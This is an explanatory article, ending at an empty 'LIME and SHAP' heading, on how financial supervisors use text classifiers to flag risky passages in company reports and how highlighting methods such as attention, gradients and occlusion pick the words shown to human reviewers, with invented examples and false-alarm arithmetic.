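# Highlighting risk passages in company disclosures for human reviewers

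## What supervisors look for in company reports, and why a person reviews each flag

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public must report regularly on how they are doing. Each report combines tables of figures with prose, called the *narrative disclosure*, which describes the business, lists risk factors, gives management's commentary on the year's results, and often makes claims about sustainability. Investors need this prose for what the tables leave out, such as why sales rose and what could make them fall. It can also mislead more easily than a table, because a paragraph can leave a false impression even when every sentence in it is accurate.

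Financial supervisors are the public bodies that police company reports. In the United States this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most countries have a counterpart. Supervisory staff read narrative disclosure for signs that a company has misstated its results, is running short of money, or is making claims it cannot support. The volume of filings makes this difficult. The SEC receives more than 4,500 a day, according to Gerig's slides on SEC data, which is why there is interest in software that picks out the passages most worth a person's time.

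Recent SEC practice on companies' claims about artificial intelligence gives a fair idea of what a suspicious passage looks like. Donohue (2026), a law-firm partner writing for companies that face this scrutiny, listed common problems. Risk factors mention generic AI risks that do not match how the company uses the technology, management commentary credits AI with wider margins "without a clear basis", and product plans do not fit the budget or staffing. In early 2025, the SEC settled charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over false and misleading statements about its flagship voice product. The agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, has since said his main concern is whether people are "making accurate disclosures", according to the National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026).

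Every item on that list is a mismatch between a sentence and something outside it, such as a budget, a contract, or a product's actual performance. Rereading the sentence can't confirm the mismatch, so a person has to check it against the outside evidence.

The *reviewer* is an investigator, examiner or analyst who knows company reports but has no training in machine learning. When a passage looks suspicious, the reviewer can drop the matter, ask the company a question, or refer the case to the colleagues who bring enforcement actions. SEC staff ask companies questions in written comments. A question takes a letter from the supervisor and some work from the company, but a referral can open an investigation, so the reviewer needs better grounds for a referral.

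### An invented example

The following four sentences come from a fictional company's annual report, and every number attached to them is also invented.

- S1: "Revenue rose 18% in the year."
- S2: "The increase includes sales to two distributors that may return unsold goods."
- S3: "The lenders waived a breach of the interest-cover covenant in November."
- S4: "The directors remain confident in the group's prospects."

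Suppose a supervisor runs a *classifier* over this passage for the risk label "revenue may be overstated". A classifier is a program that has learned from texts labelled by people to give a new text a number, called the *classifier score*. The supervisor also sets a *threshold*, say 0.70. If the passage scores 0.80, it passes the threshold and the program raises a *flag*, which means only that the passage may signal the risk and that a person should look at it. The screen may then show a *highlight*, which marks some of the words, perhaps all of S2, as the grounds for the flag.

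S2 bears most directly on the label. If the distributors can return the goods, some of the 18% may never turn into cash, and the company may have counted it as revenue too early. S3 concerns a different problem, which is that the company's profits did not cover its interest bill by the margin its lenders required. That is a sign of distress and conceivably a motive for inflating the sales figure, but it is not evidence that anyone did. S4 could appear in almost any annual report.

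The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the notes to the accounts show that the company set aside a sensible amount for returns. If the notes don't cover this, the obvious next step is to ask the company how much of the increase came from the two distributors and how it accounted for their right to return goods. A referral would need more evidence, such as an answer that the company's own shipping records contradict. Even an honest company would have written S2, because narrative disclosure is meant to tell investors about terms such as the right of return. A classifier that has learned to react to such sentences will therefore flag candid companies along with evasive ones.

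### From word counts to trained classifiers

In his speech *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, Bauguess (2017), then the SEC's acting chief economist, described how the agency came to use such tools and was frank about what had not worked. He spoke for himself and not for the Commission.

Shortly after the 2008 financial crisis began, SEC staff started analyzing text with word counts and regular expressions, which are patterns for finding set phrases. In one early test, they counted how often companies mentioned credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, to see whether company filings could have given warning of the risks in them. Three banks mentioned the swaps in their annual reports in 1998, and by 2004 more than 100 companies had. The big increase came in 2009, when the crisis was already well under way. Press coverage rose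 only slightly earlier, with a tenfold increase in articles in 2008. Bauguess pointed out a bigger problem than the timing. Even if the mentions had risen sooner, someone would still have needed to know to count credit default swaps.

The SEC's staff addressed that problem with a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together across many documents into topics and measures how much of each document belongs to each topic. This is called unsupervised learning because nobody has to name the topics or label examples beforehand. Staff tried it for sorting the tips and complaints the SEC receives. They also compared the reports of companies that had faced enforcement actions over their financial reporting with those of other companies, and found that the first group made less use of a topic about discussing performance.

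That last result is hard to show with a highlight because the signal was a relative absence. A highlight can only mark words that a company wrote, so it can't show where the company should have written more.

Supervised learning came next, and it produces flags like those in the invented example. People supply the labels, which are findings from past examinations. The algorithm learns from them which patterns of language went with misconduct, then scores new filings by how closely they resemble the old cases. The speech's example concerns investment advisers, firms that manage or advise on other people's money and file their own reports with the SEC. In the first stage, unsupervised methods picked out unusual filings by their topics and by their tone, which staff measured by counting financial terms with negative connotations. In the second stage, another algorithm combined those results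 with past examination outcomes to predict each adviser's risk.

Bauguess reported that in back-tests (trials on old filings whose outcomes the staff already knew) the algorithms were "five times better than random" at identifying language that could merit a referral to enforcement. It is an impressive figure and a slippery one, because he did not give the base rate, meaning the share of all filings that deserve a referral. On the natural reading, a filing that the model picks is five times as likely to deserve referral as one drawn blindly from the pile:

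$$\text{precision} = 5 \times \text{base rate}$$

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, and *recall* is the share of items deserving a flag that received one. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 filings deserve a referral and a model flags 100. Flagging 100 at random would catch two of the 20 on average. A model five times better than chance catches ten, so its precision is 10% and its recall is 50%. Reviewers then have 90 false alarms to clear, and ten filings that deserve a referral go unflagged. If 100 of the 1,000 filings deserved a referral, a model five times better than chance would have a precision of 50%, and reviewers would have 50 false alarms to clear instead of 90.

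Another weakness of the back-test is that it can credit a model only with finding misconduct that examiners had already discovered. Fraud is a hidden variable. In the words of the speech, "You don't see it until it's found." If a filing hid a fraud nobody caught, the back-test would count a flag as a false alarm and the absence of a flag as a correct pass. The result also concerns advisers' filings, so it is only indirect evidence about annual reports and prospectuses.

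### Why the prediction is not enough

Bauguess's first reason for keeping people involved was false alarms. He warned that an apparently heightened risk of misconduct often has an innocent explanation, and said expert staff know to examine the models' output critically. The models helped staff decide whom to examine first.

His second reason was that a machine-learning prediction "cannot – and should not – be the sole basis of an enforcement action", and the SEC still needs corroboration such as witness testimony or documents. His remark that higher-level reasoning by machines remained an elusive hope has dated, but the argument about proof still holds because it does not depend on how good the model is. A high score shows only that a passage resembles passages that went with misconduct elsewhere, not what this company did. In the invented case, no score could reveal whether the distributors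 sent the goods back.

Apart from any legal duty of human oversight, a supervisor has to justify what it does with a flag. Resch (2026), in *Weekend Reading*, argues that when software flags a bank for poor risk culture, the supervisor must be able to explain to colleagues, the bank and, if necessary, a court how the assessment was made, what data it used and where human judgement entered. A reviewer who can report only that the score was high cannot give that explanation.

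### Tools in use, prototypes and plans

Supervisors talk a lot about technology, and it takes some care to tell which tools they already use and which they are still testing or planning to build.

The SEC uses machine learning on company filings, though public descriptions of this work are general. In an interview that appears to date from late 2024, Dave Bottom, then the agency's chief AI officer, credited the technology with identifying "latent risk issues" in filings. Staff use it to run risk and trend analyses on the SEC's public database of filings and to assess disclosures more efficiently, according to FedScoop's *Inside the SEC's AI approach*. His successor, Szczepanik (2025), wrote in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* that staff now also have access to several large language models inside secure systems.

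The SEC also announces an inventory of its AI use cases for 2025 on a web page that it has updated since 2024 (SEC, 2024). One use that Gerig cites from the inventory is a tool that summarises comment letters from the public, which analyses text but does not judge company reports. Under the process that Szczepanik set out, SEC divisions can propose withholding use cases from the public where the law or government policy calls for it. If the public inventory did not list a classifier for misleading disclosures, the SEC might therefore still have one.

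India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), already uses AI on the documents that companies publish when they first offer shares, and its officials have credited the systems with flagging potential concerns more efficiently, as reported in Business Standard's *Sebi to deploy AI tool to track misleading ads, finfluencer content*. No error rates accompany that claim. In August 2026, Business Standard reported that SEBI wants to extend AI surveillance from trading data to corporate filings. A team is working on a dedicated model that would flag misstatements and manipulation in quarterly results without waiting for an investor to complain. SEBI's in-house models now generate the alerts behind most of its trading enforcement, but its investigations of companies still start largely from complaints. Quarterly results consist mostly of figures, so it is unclear how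 much prose the new model would process.

Accounts of two European systems explain the reviewer's role more clearly, although both systems deal mainly with supervisory documents rather than company disclosures to investors. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, runs two models on inspection documents. One proposes what to flag, and the other checks the proposal against the source text for anything the first made up. FINMA's staff make the final decision, according to a summary of a speech by the regulator's chair in GFTN's *The Global State of SupTech* (2026). The European Central Bank built Athena to help more than 1,000 bank supervisors search and classify over 5 million documents. Its developers told Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023) that supervisors read the text in context, assess it and send back corrections from which the models learn.

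Other work is still experimental. The Italian regulator Consob has a prototype for green-bond documents. Staff at the Ontario Securities Commission tested large language models on ten years of management commentary from Canada's larger listed companies, measuring how often the companies mentioned AI and in what tone. The commission's announcement, *OSC analysis highlights increasing mentions and diverging sentiment in AI disclosures* (2025), describes the study as exploratory.

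### What the surveys count

The newest survey of authorities comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators. IOSCO (2026), published on 18 June 2026, covers supervisory technology, or suptech, in 49 jurisdictions. The answers were more than a year old by then, since FINMA led the fieldwork in early 2025, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). Efficiency was the most common motive, cited by 92% of authorities, and 86% rated cyber and data security risks a high or critical barrier. IOSCO found that authorities rely mainly on mid-level technology, with transaction data and traditional fraud tools behind it, and that funding gaps are slowing their plans for machine learning. These findings cover all kinds of suptech, so they group regulators that automate data collection with those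 that classify text.

Resch reports a figure from another survey, the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, that 23% of authorities use AI for large-scale text analysis. With 148 respondents, that would be about 34 authorities. The category also includes complaints, board minutes and correspondence, so the number that analyse company disclosures this way could be a good deal smaller. The World Economic Forum (2025) repeats the same report's count of 197 authorities with at least one suptech tool, up from 54 in 2022. Since 197 is more than the 148 that responded in 2025, the total presumably includes authorities from earlier rounds, and some of the growth may reflect wider counting. Resch also has an interest here, as director of partnerships at Digital Transformation Solutions, which produced the 2024 edition with the Cambridge SupTech Lab, publisher of *The SupTech Pulse Bi-Weekly Newsletter 16*.

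*Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024) surveyed 32 supervisory authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Some 72% had at least one tool that they considered successfully deployed, but only 53% had one that had become indispensable to their work. Almost all the authorities that measured success looked at how much staff used the tool, and only a small minority looked at how many supervisory problems it found. Many of the tools that never became indispensable lacked a screen that supervisors could use directly, or had one that took specialist skills to operate. Supervisors were lukewarm at best about tools that added a step to their existing work.

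## How a passage comes to be flagged

The way a program flags a passage determines what it can show a reviewer. A program that counts words can mark the words it counted, but one that scores a whole report at once needs a further step to identify which sentences affected the score, and that step can go wrong. The main methods are word lists, topic models, language models trained to label sentences, and large language models prompted to classify a passage and quote their evidence.

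### Word lists

Someone lists words that suggest trouble, and the program flags any passage where they occur often enough. Highlighting these words takes no extra work, because they are the only reason for the flag.

Choosing which words to flag is difficult because a word that is negative in everyday English can be neutral in an annual report. "Liability," for example, is the ordinary name for a debt, so using a list of negative words from everyday English would mark every balance sheet as bad news. In their 2011 paper *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald drew up a list for financial text instead, and later researchers have built it into more elaborate models.

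Even a good list can flag the wrong sentence. In the invented passage about the two distributors, a list containing "breach", "default" and "litigation" would match only S3, where the lenders waived a breach of a covenant. It would miss S2, the sentence that bears on overstated revenue, because "return", "unsold" and "goods" are too common in healthy companies' reports to be on the list. A company that knows the list can also avoid the words on it.

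Counting words can pick up style as well as bad news. The survey *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021) reports that Moffitt and Burns (2009) compared 25 linguistic cues across 202 fraudulent and non-fraudulent 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the SEC. The fraudulent reports had more complex words, more words signalling achievement and cause, and more qualifying conjunctions. These differences between groups of reports are hard to use on a single passage. For example, a highlight on "although" would correctly show what the program had counted but give the reviewer nothing to follow up.

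### Topic models

A topic model, like the one SEC staff tried, uses a document's word counts to work out how much of it covers each topic, for instance 30% sales and 10% borrowing. *What Are You Saying?* uses topics to detect misreporting. It measures what managers disclose, whereas earlier text research measured how they write, and it tests whether topics improve detection when added to financial figures and measures of style.

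The model does not use word order, so "profit turned into loss" and "loss turned into profit" produce the same counts. Tan and Kok (2024), in *Explainable Risk Classification in Financial Reports*, identify this as the method's notable limitation, because meaning in financial text often depends on word order.

A reviewer could see a chart comparing the company's topic shares with those of similar companies, along with the most typical words of each topic. The screen could also colour each topic's words in the text, but this would explain little if the flag came from an unusual topic share across the whole report. The topic names also need care, because the model produces only groups of words and a person has to name them. The group "distributors, volume, price, orders" could be named "sales growth" or "distribution".

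### Language models that label sentences

BERT, a language model from Google, represents each word using the words on both sides of it, so "return" in "may return unsold goods" gets a different representation from "return" in "return to growth". Developers train such a model on a huge body of general text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. FinBERT is a version for financial text, and ClimateBERT is one for climate text.

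A model fine-tuned to label sentences takes one sentence at a time and outputs a score for each label. This makes highlighting simple, because the screen marks the sentence the model scored, but the reviewer still can't tell which words raised the score. The model also can't take account of a note forty pages later that explains the sentence.

Sentence scores can be combined into a score for a whole company. *AWARE-FX* (Wang, 2026) did this for Hong Kong companies' disclosures about currency hedging, the use of contracts to protect against exchange-rate moves. A search step retrieved 543,527 candidate snippets covering 24,909 company-years. Rules and classifiers then assessed the snippets, and the system combined the top three for each company-year into a score. A reviewer who doubts a score could check the snippets it came from.

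Wang cautions that the scores measure how much hedging a company talks about, and a company can talk about hedging without doing much of it. The accuracy check was small. A single researcher coded 300 of the snippets, so there is no way to know whether a second coder would have agreed.

### Large language models that quote their evidence

A large language model takes in instructions as well as text. A supervisor could define the risk "revenue may be overstated", supply the passage, and ask the model for a yes or no and the words that support its answer, copied from the passage. The model responds in text, which for the invented passage might be "yes" followed by "may return unsold goods". This method doesn't require collecting thousands of labelled examples first, though the supervisor still needs some to find out how often the model is right.

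The screen can then mark the quoted words in S2 if they appear there. A text search can confirm that they do, and will catch a quotation that the model made up. FINMA's second model does a similar job by checking the first model's proposals against the source document. Neither check shows that the quoted words led the model to answer yes. The model generates the answer and the quotation separately, and it can attach a sensible quotation to an answer it reached some other way.

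Limited evidence suggests that models judge risk poorly without many labelled examples. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (Tan and Kok, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2 with half a billion, on sorting companies into three risk bands from management's commentary. Given a single worked example, the models did little better than guessing, and their rankings tended to run slightly in the wrong direction. After fine-tuning on thousands of reports, both performed nearly as well as the specialist systems. Both models are much smaller than those a supervisor might use now, and the risk bands were based on later share returns, which a reader could not find in the text. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether a current model can spot a sentence on return rights.

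### The Consob prototype

Consob's prototype for green bonds combines sentence models with a word list. A green bond raises money that the issuer promises to spend on environmental projects, and *greenwashing* means misleading people about how green a company or product is. Paterlini, Nicolodi and colleagues built the prototype at the University of Trento and Consob to help analysts decide which issuers to examine first, and they describe it in *Greenwashing alert system for EU green bonds* (2025).

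The prototype takes in a company's sustainability report for one year, converts it to plain text and extracts the sentences. Three models from the BERT family then label each one:

- ESGBERT decides whether the sentence is about the environment.
- A version of ClimateBERT decides whether it makes an environmental claim, meaning that it offers an opinion or checkable information instead of a bare mention.
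- Another version of ClimateBERT sorts the tone into risk, opportunity or neutral.

The United Nations has set 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water and climate action, and green-bond issuers often declare which goals their bonds will serve. The team's word list gives each relevant goal a set of keywords. The program next searches the report for these keywords and compares the goals it finds with the issuer's declared goals, taken from the data provider LSEG. The *mismatch* is the number of declared goals minus the number found.

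Paterlini and colleagues ran the prototype on English-language reports from 195 European issuers. On average, about 35% of sentences were environmental, 6% were environmental claims, and just over 1% mentioned a goal. They used one report of 2,465 sentences to show how much reading the prototype could save.

| What the analyst reads | Sentences | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 2,465 | 4 hours |
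| Environmental sentences | 892 | 1.5 hours |
| Environmental claims | 127 | 12 minutes |
| Sentences on the goals | 21 | 2 minutes |

The estimates come from an online reading-time calculator rather than from timing analysts. The twelve minutes covers only reading the 127 sentences, and checking even one claim against what the company did could take longer.

Optimism is common in these reports, so an upbeat tone about the goals does not make a report unusual. Among environmental sentences, about 27% were labeled as having an opportunity tone and 11% a risk tone. Among sentences on the goals, about 55% had an opportunity tone and about 4% a risk tone.

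#### Two test cases

The team searched news databases and regulators' websites for greenwashing and found 40 alleged or confirmed cases, 27 of them involving listed companies. Only two of those companies had issued green bonds in the period and suited the test, and neither case had been confirmed.

Issuer A is a financial institution. In 2023, a whistleblower accused it of lending more to coal, oil and gas companies while claiming to have a net-zero target. It had declared eight goals from 2022, and the prototype found no mention of three of them in the issuer's reports. Issuer B is an energy company that non-profit groups sued in 2021 over an advertising campaign. It had declared no goals, so the prototype had nothing to compare. Paterlini and colleagues treated the lack of a declaration as a possible sign of poor transparency.

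The tone results don't match well either. Issuer B's opportunity tone rose for years and fell after the accusation. Issuer A's opportunity tone had been falling since 2020, well before the whistleblower came forward, while its risk tone had been rising. The team described the two patterns as similar, which seems to overstate the resemblance. An alert for unusually upbeat language would have become less and less likely to flag Issuer A as the accusation approached.

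These cases aren't an independent test, because the team set the provisional alert rules after looking at the same two companies. Paterlini and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype "has not yet been fully validated and tested", mainly because there are so few confirmed cases. They also warned that the keywords may miss relevant sentences and that the text search would miss any goals a report presents in a figure.

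In 2023, 27 of the 180 issuers with reports had a mismatch of exactly three, the same as Issuer A. An alert set at that level would flag at least those 27. Some may deserve a question, but nobody has checked how many.

#### The follow-up paper

Nicolodi, Paterlini and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Development Goals omission and environmental sentiment metric for greenwashing*, tried to get round the shortage of cases by looking for patterns across 898 reports from the 195 issuers. They turned the mismatch into a proportion:

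$$\text{omission index} = 1 - \frac{\text{goals found}}{\text{goals declared}}$$

Issuer A declared eight goals and five were found, so its index is 0.375. The index is undefined for Issuer B because the formula would divide by zero.

Reports that discussed the environment in a more upbeat tone tended to omit slightly more of their declared goals. A report whose share of opportunity sentences was ten percentage points higher had an index about 0.03 higher, or about a quarter of one goal for an issuer that declared eight. The team had also expected issuers to hide omissions behind general environmental talk, but the data did not support this.

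They then built a measure of tone that doesn't need declared goals. It counts the environmental sentences with an opportunity tone and compares the count with other issuers' counts for the same year. They checked the measure against whether LSEG recorded any environmental, social or governance (ESG) controversy for the issuer and whether anyone had publicly accused the issuer of greenwashing. To find accusations, they asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for accusations with sources, then checked the answers by hand.

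The table gives the coefficients on tone from their regressions. All the regressions control for company size, year and sector, and those in the right-hand column also control for the issuer's ESG score, which rates its performance on environmental, social and governance issues. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Without ESG score | With ESG score |
|---|---|---|
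| Controversy, same year | 0.600* | 0.347* |
| Controversy, next year | 0.604* | 0.362* |
| Greenwashing accusation, same year | 0.327* | 0.179 |
| Greenwashing accusation, next year | 0.086 | −0.135 |

The link between upbeat language and controversies remains after controlling for the ESG score. The coefficient of 0.347 means that the odds of a controversy were about 41% higher for each additional standard deviation of upbeat language. The link with greenwashing accusations, which a greenwashing alert would rely on, is much weaker. It is no longer significant after controlling for the ESG score, and it disappears when predicting accusations a year ahead. According to the paper's Italian summary, both links remain after these controls, but the regression table supports this only for controversies.

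Larger companies and those with better ESG scores also attracted more controversies and accusations, probably because more people watch them. Nicolodi and colleagues described the measure as support for expert judgement and did not report how accurately it picks out individual companies, so readers cannot tell how many of its alerts would be right.

### What a label from share prices means

A classifier's highlights indicate only what it was trained to predict. For ClimateBERT, people labelled each sentence by its subject. SEC staff used the findings of past examinations as labels, which at least concern misconduct. Tan and Kok trained FinBERT-XRC and TinyXRA, two models that explain their scores, on labels based on how share prices moved after each company filed its report.

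FinBERT-XRC takes in management's commentary from a 10-K and predicts whether the company is "risky". Its label comes from how much the shares swung between the 6th and the 252nd day after filing:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the return on day $t$ that broad market factors do not explain, and $n$ is the number of days. Squaring makes a 10% jump count as much as a 10% fall. If the invented company attracted a takeover bid and its shares rose sharply, its report could be labelled "risky", and the model would learn to associate the report's words with risk. If the company had faked its sales and nobody found out that year, the share price might stay steady and the label would be "non-risky". Tan and Kok acknowledged that their measure wrongly counts gains as risk. They also had not evaluated the explanations.

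Tan and Kok's examples show what a reviewer would get. In risky reports, the model gave high weight to "aggressive", "plaintiffs" and "primarily increased labor expenses". For one risky company, they printed the five sentences with the highest attention values, the model's internal weights, which the system uses to rank sentences. Some of these sentences describe falling sales and an operating loss, but the second-ranked one says only that revenue comes from fees under contracts with scanning facilities and physical rehabilitation practices. The values of the first and fifth sentences differ by 0.00001, so the ranking means very little. Tan and Kok also chose which telling phrases to put in bold, which makes the list look more persuasive than the model's raw output.

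In one word cloud, the name of a company, AMCON, stands out as a sign of risk. Its shares had fallen from $60 to $20, and Tan and Kok presented the name as a success for the method. But highlighting a company's own name would be useless to a supervisor, or even harmful, because it gives the reviewer nothing to check and could cause every later report to be flagged because of one bad year.

TinyXRA uses a better label, which keeps volatility and adds three measures of returns: *skewness*, which shows whether large moves tend to be gains or losses, *kurtosis*, which shows how often extreme moves occur, and the *Sortino ratio*, which compares returns with downward moves only. For each measure, Tan and Kok sorted companies into the bottom 30%, the middle 40% and the top 30%. The text predicted the size of price swings far better than their direction. In the 2024 test, the rank correlation between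 prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, was 0.80 for volatility and 0.31 for skewness. One plausible reason is that the text shows what kind of business a company is in. A small drug developer's shares swing more than a water company's, even if neither company has misled anyone.

Tan and Kok acknowledged that a simple method based on word frequencies came close to TinyXRA and sometimes beat it. This result is consistent with TinyXRA picking up an industry's vocabulary more than subtleties in how managers write.

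The bands also cause difficulty for supervisors because they are relative. However calm the year, 30% of companies fall into the top band, which in 2024 meant 1,371 companies. Volatility may help supervisors find distressed companies, since shares in a failing company tend to swing, but a highlight from either model marks words associated with volatile share prices, not evidence of misconduct.

### Signals with no words to mark

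The SEC's topic-model result was one signal that a highlight can't show, and research on fraudulent companies has found a similar one. In *Do fraudulent firms produce abnormal disclosure?*, Hoberg and Lewis (2017) compared management's commentary at fraudulent companies with what they would have expected from similar non-fraudulent companies. The fraudulent companies gave fewer details about the sources of their performance but said more about its positive aspects. Wildy (2017), summarising the study for the CFA Institute, adds that these companies said less about the management team. The unusual text helped predict fraud in reports that the researchers had not used to find the pattern.

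Fraudulent companies praise their performance more and explain it less, which is more precise than saying they talk about it less. This also fits with Moffitt and Burns's finding that fraudulent reports use more causal words, since a manager can write "due to strong demand" several times without giving any detail that a reader could check.

Suppose companies like the one in the invented example devote 12% of their commentary to explaining why sales moved, and this company devotes 4%. A program could raise a flag because of this gap, and the screen might then mark S1, "Revenue rose 18% in the year", as the place where an explanation should follow. The flag would reflect only how little explanation follows S1, but a reviewer could easily take it as a sign that the 18% is wrong.

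The extra praise is also hard to mark. A sentence like S4, in which the directors remain confident, is not suspicious on its own. The warning sign is having more such sentences than similar companies do, and highlighting all of them would make that comparison hard to see.

A checklist works better than a highlight here, and Consob's mismatch is already close to one. For Issuer A, the screen could list the eight declared goals, with the sentences found for five of them and blanks beside the other three. The reviewer could then search the report for what is missing. But this works only because the issuer declared its goals, so the reviewer knows what should be there. Nobody publishes a list of the reasons a company should give for its sales, so the program has to infer them from other companies, and a company may say less than others because its business is simpler.

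### Why most flags can be false alarms

Because most passages in company reports are harmless, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a supervisor runs one over 10,000 passages, of which 100 deserve follow-up. Its recall is 80%, so it flags 80 of those 100. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless passages that it flags, is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless passages.

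$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%$$

The reviewer receives 575 flags, and about six in seven are wrong. At ten minutes per flag, the reviewer needs 96 hours to check them all, including more than 82 hours on false alarms.

The general formula shows which numbers matter. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

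When $b$ is 1%, the false-alarm rate has a weight of 0.99 and recall has a weight of 0.01, so even perfect recall would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. For half the flags to be correct with recall still at 80%, the supervisor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

Raising the threshold is the usual way to cut false alarms, but it also lowers recall somewhat. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and recall to 60%. The reviewer now gets 60 good flags and 99 bad ones, a precision of 38%, but the program misses the other 40 passages that deserved follow-up. The best threshold depends on how much staff time the supervisor has and how much harm a missed case does.

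The formula also explains why published results can look much better than results in daily use. Tan and Kok tested FinBERT-XRC on a set with one risky report for every three non-risky ones, and they left out the companies in between, which are the hardest to classify. At that base rate of 25%, the classifier in this example would have a precision of 84% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A supervisor who wants to know how many false alarms to expect has to test the classifier on passages as they arrive, including the thousands that show no sign of risk.

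## How the highlighted words are chosen

Tools that don't use word lists usually need a second calculation, in addition to the classifier score, to choose which words to highlight. Two tools could therefore run the same classifier and raise the same flags but highlight different sentences.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* that the second calculation can happen before, during or after classification. If it happens afterwards, the program has to work out what influenced an existing score, and it can get this wrong even when the score is right.

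### Attention weights

Some models give each part of a text a weight while classifying it, and a screen can mark the parts with the largest weights. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, did this with film reviews. Their model turns each sentence $i$ into a list of numbers, or vector, $h_i$, and compares it with a vector $c$ learned in training. In the usual version of this calculation, the weight is

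$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(c \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c \cdot h_j)}$$

The model then multiplies each sentence vector by its weight, adds up the results, and classifies the total. Highlighting takes no extra computation, even on a long report, because the model has to calculate the weights anyway.

The weights are always positive and add up to one, so even a harmless passage has a top sentence, and a sentence that lowers the score can have a large weight. Larger models have many sets of weights. The standard version of BERT has 144, so whoever builds the screen has to pick one or average several. That choice affects which words the reviewer sees highlighted.

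Strout and her colleagues also trained a second model on the same reviews, using sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label. The two models were about equally accurate, at 88.5% and 90%. But their top three sentences had no overlap in 33.5% of the reviews, and they had the same top sentence in only 18.6%. If a supervisor retrains its classifier, the highlights could change even though the accuracy hardly does. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's decisions.

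### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when the input changes slightly. If $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $f$ is the classifier score, a common measure of the word's importance is

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Developers already use gradients to train models, and a single backward pass produces them for every word. This takes about as much computing as a couple of extra classifications, though a long report takes a lot of memory. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which a supervisor that rents a large language model over the internet usually doesn't have.

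Gradients can miss important words because they describe only very small changes. Suppose a score rises with each mention of returnable goods and then levels off. In a passage with plenty of mentions, the gradient for "return" would be close to zero, although deleting all the mentions would lower the score sharply. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank text $x'$ to the real one:

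$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, this means calculating the gradient at dozens of points or more. Someone also has to decide what counts as a blank text, and the points along the path don't correspond to any words a company could write.

### Removing text and scoring again

Occlusion is easier to explain to a reviewer. The program removes one piece of text, scores what remains and records the drop:

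$$d_i = f(\text{full text}) - f(\text{text without } i)$$

Suppose the invented passage about the two distributors scores 0.82 for "revenue may be overstated".

| Sentence removed | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| S1, revenue rose 18% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| S2, distributors may return goods | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| S3, lenders waived a covenant breach | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| S4, directors remain confident | 0.84 | −0.02 |

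S2 raises the score most, and without it the passage would score well below the 0.70 threshold. S4 slightly lowers the score, but a screen that marked only sentences that raise it would hide this. S3 has the second-largest effect, even though a covenant breach isn't evidence of overstated revenue. The classifier may have learned from past cases that the two problems often occur together, so the highlight could accurately show what raised the score and still point the reviewer to weak evidence.

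The drops add up to 0.53, but the score is 0.82, so the drops are not shares of the score. It would be wrong for a screen to describe S2 as "half the risk", even though its drop of 0.41 is half of 0.82.

#### Words, sentences or paragraphs

The program can remove smaller or larger pieces. Suppose deleting only "return" takes the score to 0.66, only "distributors" to 0.71, and only "unsold" to 0.74. The screen would then mark three scattered words, and the reviewer would have to work out how they fit together. Deleting a word can also change the meaning of the rest. Without "may", S2 refers to distributors "that return unsold goods", which is a stronger warning and might raise the score.

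If the program removed the whole paragraph, the score might fall to 0.05, but this would show only that the reason is somewhere in the paragraph, which the reviewer already knew from the flag. Sentences are a reasonable compromise in this example, although S2 would be easier to scan if the screen marked only its last four words. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite one finding that people prefer short runs of words to single words, but few studies have compared the options.

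Smaller units also take more computing time. Occlusion runs the classifier once on the full text and once for each piece removed, so the passage needs five runs for its four sentences or 38 for its 37 words. The sustainability report in the Consob example had 2,465 sentences. If each run on the whole report took two seconds, removing every sentence in turn would take about 82 minutes. Most systems avoid this by scoring short passages separately.

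#### When two sentences hide each other

Removing one sentence at a time works badly when a company repeats itself. Suppose the passage has a fifth sentence, S5: "Distributors may send back stock they have not sold." The new passage scores 0.83, compared with 0.81 without S2, 0.82 without S5 and 0.41 without both.

Removing only S2 lowers the score by just 0.02, and removing only S5 lowers it by 0.01, because the remaining sentence gives the classifier the same information. Removing both lowers the score by 0.42. If the drop for S3 stayed near 0.12, the screen would mark the covenant breach as the main reason and leave both sentences about returns unmarked.

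The program could also test pairs of sentences, but a report with 2,465 sentences has about three million pairs, and a company may state an important fact more than twice.

### LIME and SHAP

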